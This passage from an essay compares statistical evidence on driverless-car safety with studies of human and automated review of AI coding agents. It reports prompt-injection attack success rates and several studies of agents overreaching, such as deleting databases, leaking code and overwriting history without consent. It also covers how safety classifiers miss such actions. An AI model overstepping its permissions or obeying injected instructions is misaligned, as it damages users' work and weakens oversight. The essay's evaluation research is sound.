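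The figures can also change for the same reasons as in the invented driving example. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. A likely explanation is that the agent became more capable, and the higher success rate supports this. But employees may also have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, and neither figure measures how often it did damage.

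Researchers could correct the interruption data much as Waymo corrected its disengagement data. They could save a copy of the user's files at each interruption, let the agent continue in an isolated environment, and check whether it caused harm. Unlike Waymo's researchers, they could repeat this many times from the same starting point and estimate a probability instead of relying on one outcome. They would still need to simulate any outside services and people the agent was dealing with. They would also have to inspect a random sample of uninterrupted sessions to find harm that users failed to notice.

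## How much can be learned from rare accidents

Serious accidents are rare for both people and machines, so a dangerous system can run for a long time without one. How much we can learn from a clean record depends on how many accidents human operators would have had over the same exposure. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would by now have had many crashes that caused injuries but still only a few that caused deaths.

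### The rule of three

Researchers usually model counts of rare accidents with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. If m is the number of accidents expected over some amount of exposure, then:

Probability of exactly k accidents = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The probability of no accidents is therefore e^(−m), which is about 5 percent when m is 3. If a system completes n units of exposure without an accident, any true rate above 3/n would have produced such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. This is the rule of three:

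95 percent upper bound on the rate, after no incidents = 3 / n

The true rate may be far below this bound, which is only the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record.

If a coding assistant completes 1,000 tasks without an incident, the upper bound on its incident rate is 3 per 1,000 tasks. That is slightly below the developers' rate of 4 per 1,000 in the first invented example, which is some evidence that the assistant does better. But for a mistake that people make once in a million tasks, the company would need 3 million tasks without an incident to show that the assistant is no worse. At 10,000 tasks a month, that would take 25 years.

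Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

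Commercial fleets can be much larger than that. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and it added about 92 million in the same four areas in the first half of 2026. At the newer pace, it would take less than two years to drive 300 million miles, the rounded requirement used in Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. Koopman's forecast that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death, based on 50,000 rides a week, is out of date.

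Derek Jones, a software engineer, raised the same objection to Kalra and Paddock in an exchange reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025). He called their estimate of 400 years of test driving "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini, who studies software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test drives can prove a car safe enough for mass use before mass use begins. They were right on that question. Waymo reached hundreds of millions of miles by carrying passengers while its fatal crash rate was still unknown.

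### Deaths in Waymo's record

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. In the same places and years, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in:

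2.2 per 100 million miles × 50 million miles = 1.1 fatal crashes

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes with probability e^(−1.1), or about one third, so the clean record showed very little. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate.

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 6 fatal crashes over that distance. Having none would be strong evidence that their rate is lower, because the chance of that at the human rate is only about 1 in 400. But on January 19, 2025, less than three weeks after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a man. One of the vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according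 to Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots. This counts as a fatal crash for Waymo because the human total also includes cars that someone else hit.

CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This death does not affect the calculation because it happened after June and outside the areas Waymo counts.

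Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains only about three crashes. The number of fatal crashes up to June 2026 is therefore probably between one and three, unless others are among the cases for which Waymo has no police report. The conclusion depends on which number is right.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate ratio | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% upper bound on the ratio |
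|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.8% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 6% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 15% | 1.30 |

If there was only one fatal crash, we can be fairly confident that Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. With two or three, a lower rate would still be the best estimate, but chance could explain the difference. The human rate may also be too high for this comparison, because Teoh and colleagues included all types of vehicle. Kalra and Paddock note that deaths per mile are about 20 times higher for motorcycles than for vehicles overall. If the benchmark excluded motorcycles, we would expect fewer than 6 fatal crashes, and the evidence that Waymo's rate is lower would be weaker.

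### Why more human data does not help

Human drivers' 222 billion miles cannot make up for the small number of Waymo miles. If a is the number of autonomous incidents and h the number of human ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate ratio runs approximately from the ratio divided by F to the ratio multiplied by F, where:

F = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/h))

The comparison of all police-reportable crashes includes 64 Waymo crashes (a) and 900,509 crashes by human drivers (h). Since 1/a is 0.016 and 1/h is about 0.000001, almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. F is 1.28, which reproduces the published interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The intervals from Teoh and colleagues are much wider for individual types of crash.

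| Type of crash | Waymo | Human | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 900,509 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 96,452 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 18,723 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 11,198 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The cyclist result is based on only three crashes, which are consistent with anything from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it, so it may look worse than the others only by chance. More driving has since provided clearer evidence. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 predicted by its benchmark.

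Waymo shows the same thing with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. It kept these numbers fixed and varied the number of human-driven miles in the comparison. The interval hardly changed beyond 100 million human-driven miles, so a comparison with human driving in one large city is about as precise as a comparison with human driving in the whole country.

These intervals account only for chance. They do not include errors in the benchmark, such as the choice of area that mattered so much in San Francisco, so even a very narrow interval can be centered on the wrong ratio.

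### How small a difference can be detected

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a machine is safer than people, or they can miss a real improvement. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. Finding no significant difference in a study with low power is only weak evidence that none exists.

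Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the distance required. If A is the true reduction in deaths, as a fraction, it can be rewritten for 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power as:

Deaths expected at the human rate = 6.2 × (1 − A) / A²

The distance is this number divided by the human death rate. The formula is inaccurate when it gives fewer than about 30 deaths, so the first row of this table uses exact Poisson probabilities instead.

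| True reduction in deaths | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles required |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3 | 580 million |
| 20% | 124 | 11 billion |
| 5% | 2,350 | 215 billion |

Because A is squared, detecting a reduction of 5 percent takes about 19 times as much driving as detecting one of 20 percent. Waymo can therefore confirm its improvement with much less driving than a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

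The same reasoning helps explain why Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the fatal crash rate from Teoh and colleagues, detecting an 80 percent reduction takes about 286 million miles, slightly more than the 271.3 million Waymo had driven by June. Over that distance, Waymo had roughly a two-thirds chance of detecting a true reduction of 80 percent, and only a one-in-five chance of detecting one of 50 percent.

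Measuring a death rate precisely also takes a lot of driving. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that it can take less driving to show only that an autonomous car is not much worse than human drivers, if regulators first agree on how much worse would be acceptable.

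### Using less serious accidents

Researchers can learn sooner by counting accidents that happen more often than fatal ones. In 2013, the United States had about 71 reported traffic injuries for every traffic death. The distance needed to detect a 20 percent improvement therefore falls from 11 billion miles for deaths to 161 million for injuries, and to 65 million for all reported crashes.

The cost is an extra assumption about how injuries relate to deaths:

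Rate ratio for fatal crashes = rate ratio for injury crashes × ratio of lethality

Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.18 times that of human drivers. If its injury crashes are as likely to be fatal as theirs, it should have been in about 1 fatal crash by June 2026, compared with 6 at the human fatal crash rate. Its injury crashes would have to be between five and six times as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers for the two fatal crash rates to be equal.

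Waymo's injury crashes appear to be milder than those of human drivers. About 3 of its 183 injury crashes (1.6 percent) caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 of the 1,024 (5.7 percent) that the benchmark predicted for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes has therefore probably understated the reduction in deaths so far, although the comparison of severity is based on only three Waymo crashes.

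The assumption could fail for another system. A car might almost never scrape a bumper but occasionally fail to detect a lorry across the road and drive into it at full speed. Its excellent record on minor crashes would be almost useless for predicting deaths. Similarly, a software agent that makes few small mistakes when editing files might still delete a whole database, because the two errors can have different causes.

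The choice of injury category can also bias the comparison. Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together because, if serious injuries were counted alone, a system that turned some of them into deaths would appear safer. However, the combined category gives a broken leg and a death the same weight.

### Using prior knowledge

The rule of three uses a car's mileage as the only evidence of its safety. Developers usually also have evidence from simulations, test tracks and supervised driving, and Bayesian methods combine it with the new driving record. These methods start with a probability that a claim is true and update it as evidence arrives.

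Suppose engineers believe that their car either almost never kills anyone or kills people slightly more often than human drivers do. Each mile without a death makes the first possibility a little more likely. The distance needed to reach 95 percent confidence in it depends heavily on how confident they were at the start.

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 270 million |
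| 80% | 143 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same comparison of 69 million miles with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only part of what they believe, such as how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. Many complete sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one to avoid adding optimism the engineers did not express.

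The reduction in required miles depends on a record without deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a fleet that has 43 deaths, about the number expected in 5 billion miles if it is 20 percent safer than human drivers. In that case, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. This is probably because the method uses the least favourable interpretation of the prior belief that the fleet is very safe. Once there are deaths, that interpretation is that the fleet was believed to be nearly perfect, which even a few deaths would contradict.

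The last row of the table shows the approach's main weakness. Someone who is already 95 percent confident does not need to drive at all, so an overconfident company could meet the standard without any new evidence. Strigini similarly argues that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on what one can justify beforehand. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood applied this to airliners, for which the claimed accident rate was one per billion hours. Airliners flew so few hours before certification, compared with that target, that the flying added almost nothing to what the manufacturer could already claim. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from flying alone would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

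A regulator could still use Bayesian methods if it required evidence for the starting probability and published results for several alternatives. If a car passes only when its maker is 90 percent confident in advance, the main dispute is over the basis for that figure.

### Simulations with extra danger

Researchers can also make rare situations common in a simulation and then correct for having done so. This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one lap in 10,000 in normal traffic. A simulator makes this happen on one lap in 10 and runs 2,000 laps. The automated car meets 200 dangerous drivers and crashes 50 times. Because the simulator made the situation 1,000 times too common, each crash counts as only a thousandth of one:

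50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 2,000 laps = 1 crash per 40,000 laps

Without the extra danger, it would have taken about 2 million laps to observe 50 crashes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a test of this kind, the Driving Intelligence Test, for use by organizations independent of the manufacturer. It works as follows:

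1. The researchers simulate ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving. To produce realistic crashes, they give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjust the frequency of such errors until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics.
2. At each moment, the program estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a particular move, and how likely that move is to cause a crash with the car under test.
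3. It selects the vehicle that poses the greatest risk and makes its dangerous moves more frequent, while all the others drive normally.
4. It gives each lap a weight equal to its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test, and uses these weights to calculate the crash rate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found faults they had not been looking for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes stopped and could not continue after another vehicle edged into its path. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

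A system this unsafe is an easy case for the method, because at 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. Oversampling is more useful for a car as safe as the average human driver, which would need 33 million miles to have 100 crashes. The paper does not test the method on a car that safe, so it shows that the method can identify a very unsafe system, but not that it can accurately rank two good ones.

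The result also depends on how realistic the simulation is. Its human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real data from Michigan. The researchers had adjusted the simulated errors to match real crashes, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so the estimated rate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect them.

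The program must also estimate which situations are dangerous before it can make them more common, and it does so using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the car fails in a situation that people find easy, the program does not make that situation more frequent. The weights keep the average correct over enough laps, but a limited number of laps could easily miss the failure.

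Developers could test software agents in the same way by filling the test environment with traps, such as folders that hold the only copy of someone's work. They could count how often the agent deletes one. To convert that count into a real incident rate, they would also need to know how often such folders occur in ordinary work. Traffic researchers can estimate that kind of frequency from recordings, but nobody has collected equivalent data for most office work.

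### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers can also study rare events in language models by estimating the probability that a query will lead to bad behaviour, even when that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast how risk grows as a model receives more queries.

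The method concentrates on the highest probabilities in the test set, since a few unusual queries may account for most of the risk. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 test queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a destructive command. Among 1,000 queries, the highest chance is 1 in a million, and among 10,000 it is 1 in 100,000. If the highest chance keeps rising tenfold whenever the number of queries does, the riskiest of 10 million queries will have a 1 in 100 chance. Developers could therefore anticipate trouble after release even if nothing went wrong in the test. The paper bases its extrapolation on extreme-value distributions, which describe how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

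The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the data and that real queries resemble the test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that the method does not yet include uncertainty estimates or check how well the distribution fits in each case. The paper suggests building test sets from past usage or small trials, and repeating the forecast during deployment as new queries arrive. Repeating the forecast is especially useful because people change how they use a model once they learn what it can do.

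Even with a perfect forecast of a model's accident rate, researchers would still have to estimate the human rate by counting incidents. They can run a model thousands of times on the same query, but they cannot have a developer face the same full disk a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts.

A response also differs from an accident because an agent takes many actions in a row, and the effect of each depends on the files and permissions it finds. Estimating harm therefore requires more than the probability of a destructive command.

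### When software changes

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing their software. Koopman's 20-year estimate assumed that updates never introduce a new defect, which he considers unrealistic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

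In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week. If it installed a new version in every car and had no fatal crashes in the first week, the new version's fatal crash rate could still be 39 times the human rate, by the rule of three. The miles driven with the latest version alone would therefore be almost useless as evidence about deaths. Waymo combines all 271.3 million miles to calculate its crash rates, but doing so assumes that old versions are a good guide to the new one.

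Less serious crashes are more useful for checking a new version quickly. Waymo's cars usually have about 2 injury crashes in a week of driving, compared with about 13 at the human benchmark rate. If a new version were as bad as the average driver, Waymo would probably notice within a week or two. A defect that caused only rare, fatal crashes could go unnoticed much longer.

The human accident rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. If it takes ten years to show that a fleet is as safe as today's human drivers, human drivers may by then be safer than the fleet.

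### When accidents come in groups

The model also assumes that accidents are independent. Cars that run the same software share its defects, so a confusing new road sign could cause several crashes in a week. If Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes had come in groups of four with a shared cause, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The confidence interval for the rate ratio would widen from 0.25–0.40 to about 0.19–0.52. Waymo's crash rate would still be clearly lower than that of human drivers, but a smaller difference could stop being statistically significant.

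Grouping is probably a bigger problem in tests of software agents. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without an incident, but the tasks come from only 50 companies' systems. If its failures depend mainly on how a system is set up, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 10,000. The upper bound on the share of systems in which it would fail is then 3/50, or 6 percent. Treating every task as independent would have given an upper bound of 0.03 percent per task. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing fewer tasks on each of many more systems.

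### When results decide what people see

A company can also mislead itself or others by choosing which period to measure. Suppose a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has 20 fatal crashes over several years. The gap before each crash has a 5 percent chance of being at least three times the average, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 gaps is that long. If the company counted only the miles in that gap, it could accurately report enough miles without a fatal crash to satisfy the rule of three.

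Stopping a study as soon as the results look good has a similar effect, because each check is another opportunity for a favourable result to arise by chance. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the date or mileage of the analysis in advance, or by using statistical tests designed for repeated checks. Waymo publishes its benchmarks and methods beforehand, updates its results on the schedule of the federal crash reports, and evaluates a new outcome once it has enough miles according to an earlier power analysis. These are good safeguards because the timing depends on mileage rather than on whether the latest results are favourable.

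They do not prevent selection between companies. If 20 companies with average cars each drove 275 million miles, one of them would probably have no deaths, and it would have the strongest reason to publish its mileage. Companies may also leave the data after a bad accident. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes ended the programmes of Uber and Cruise. The remaining operators are still on the road partly because they have avoided such a crash, so their combined record would make driverless cars as a group look safer than they have been.

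## Experiments comparing human approval with automated review

Researchers can compare human and automated review of an agent's actions without waiting for rare accidents by showing dangerous commands to people or automated checks and recording how many they stop. Several experiments in 2026 did this, and they come closest to measuring what a company loses when it no longer requires human approval for its agents' actions. Across the experiments, people stopped 14 to 76 percent of unsafe actions, and automated checks stopped 19 to more than 90 percent.

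### The catch-rate model

Including severity turns the earlier formula for incident rates into one for harm. For a given amount of work:

Harm that gets through = dangerous proposals × (1 − catch rate) × average severity

If the agent proposes the same commands either way and people cause no accidents of their own, replacing human approval with automated review adds risk only if the automated reviewer catches less. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, calls automated review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This model fits Codex's automated review well because the agent's permissions stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

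How rarely an agent proposes dangerous actions can matter more than how good its reviewer is. Anthropic commissioned a test in which the material an agent read contained hidden instructions meant to hijack it. The attacks succeeded in 0.09 percent of attempts against recent Claude models with no reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83 percent with an automated one. These were deliberate attacks, not accidents, but the accident rate also depends on both how often an agent proposes dangerous actions and how often the reviewer misses them.

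Comparing reviewers by catch rate can be misleading when the commands they miss differ in severity. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands, of which 90 would each cause an hour of repairs and the other 10 would each cause 100 hours. A reviewer who stops only the 90 less harmful commands has a catch rate of 90 percent but lets through 1,000 hours of repairs, while one who stops only the 10 more harmful commands has a catch rate of 10 percent and lets through 90 hours.

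Reviewers also cannot stop actions that never reach them. If a user tells the agent to run every command beginning with "python" without asking, that user's catch rate for those commands is zero. The overall catch rate is therefore the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer, multiplied by the share of those the reviewer stops.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest experiment is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved it. Anthropic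 gave the same commands to auto mode.

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6 percent) and auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often only one of them stopped a command, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
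| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode. If the commands were equally severe, replacing these testers with auto mode would reduce the harm by 87 percent.

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they stopped only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

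Anthropic was testing its own product, Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. Its article does not list the commands or say how many different ones were used. If there were only ten, the study would be a small test of auto mode even with many participants, because people can react differently to the same command while a classifier will usually give the same answer each time. The article also does not report how often either reviewer blocked harmless commands in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. But in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain its score.

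The testers were also paid to work on a stranger's files, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer who might delete a month of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. Auto mode therefore probably does catch more obvious dangers than ordinary users would, even if the size of the gap is wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the study in August 2026, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

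### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In the tester study, people blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they review more, but not the assumption that they start out perfect. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session explains only a small part of their poor result. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

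Approval rates are weak evidence of fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But a perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 percent. Neither an approval rate nor a count of interruptions shows how many dangerous actions the reviewer stopped. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of permission requests. This comparison is more suggestive because users do seem to object when they have something worth judging, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

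Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 reports of file damage to users who had approved everything in advance. If a quarter of sessions had no review and users caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the rest, the overall catch rate would be about 10 percent.

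*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 percent. It was 70 percent among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 percent among those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Warning people about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them read approval prompts.

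Over months, people may also become more lenient towards agents' finished work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the later half. They wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it.

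### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measured only decisions, but Anthropic also looked for damage in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10).

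Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent, or 0.38 times the manual rate, and auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested. This result is consistent with the tester study and has the advantage of coming from real work with real consequences.

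However, a share of flagged sessions is not an incident rate. The invented figures below show how auto mode could appear much safer without causing any less harm.

| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

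The two modes cause equal harm here, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, so harmful sessions make up a smaller share of those flagged. The systems could also flag fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, in which case its real advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of flagged sessions and total sessions in each mode.

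Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Other differences could favour manual approval. For example, auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, so each session probably includes more actions and more chances for something to go wrong.

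Even with the same users and tasks, auto mode and manual mode differ in more than the reviewer. Manual mode applies the broadest rules that let commands run without review, and auto mode does not, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no one reviewed. Dropping those rules is still a benefit of auto mode, but a company could get part of that benefit by deleting them and keeping its human reviewers.

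The grading could favour auto mode too. When the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually misclassified the action as one the user agreed to. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the harm as requested and not count it. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

### What automated checks miss

Anthropic's own earlier test had less favorable results. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

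The classifier's first stage is a quick filter that tends to block uncertain cases, and its slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter blocked. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic could therefore catch more dangerous actions by accepting more interruptions, but those might drive users to switch the check off.

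In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The test does not show how much those people would catch. Anthropic took the test's 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing.

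Other developers and testers report similar figures for their own test sets. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of the overeager actions that Trębacz and colleagues constructed, but no people judged the same actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting.

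Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate when they tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the exact target or acceptable amount of change is not. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far (95 percent confidence interval, 74 to 87 percent). Some of these were routine file edits that it is designed not to review, but it still missed 70 percent of the excessive actions it did review. It also blocked 32 percent of the acceptable actions it reviewed.

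Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81 and 17 percent to the different workload and do not regard the results as contradictory. Their requests were deliberately ambiguous, while most everyday requests are probably clearer. Their results, published in April 2026, also predate some of Anthropic's improvements. Still, ambiguity is a plausible weak point for any automated reviewer, because it has to infer what the user meant. Human approval might do better on these requests because users already know what they meant, but the test included no human participants.

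Blocking one bad command also does not guarantee that the task ends well, because the agent can try something else. If an agent tried three versions of the same harmful action and the check had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 43 percent. In practice, the check will often judge similar actions alike, and developers instruct their agents to find a safer route after a block. OpenAI's reviewer refused 7 actions in the sample of 720. Four of the refusals led to a safer alternative, and the other three made the agent stop and ask the user.

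Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring harm at the end of the task. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 682 programming tasks in which an obvious approach causes damage, such as deleting data or leaking a password. Harm occurred in 19.7 percent of tasks with no approval and in 14.8 percent with auto mode, a reduction of only a quarter. The agent and the classifier used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the experiment tests auto mode's design more than the product people use. The two arrangements also ran in different agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

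The experiment gives clearer evidence about why automated reviewers fail. A command such as "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, because its effect depends on a script that the command does not show. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the changes to a reviewing model, and undoes the command if the model objects. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, using the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. On tasks that hid the damage inside a script or program, it fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. A human approver who saw only the text of a command would also be unable to see what a hidden script does, but the experiment did not include human approvers.

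### Non-programmers supervising an assistant

People who do not write software can more easily judge whether an assistant should read their messages than whether a shell command is safe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 such people. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

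| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

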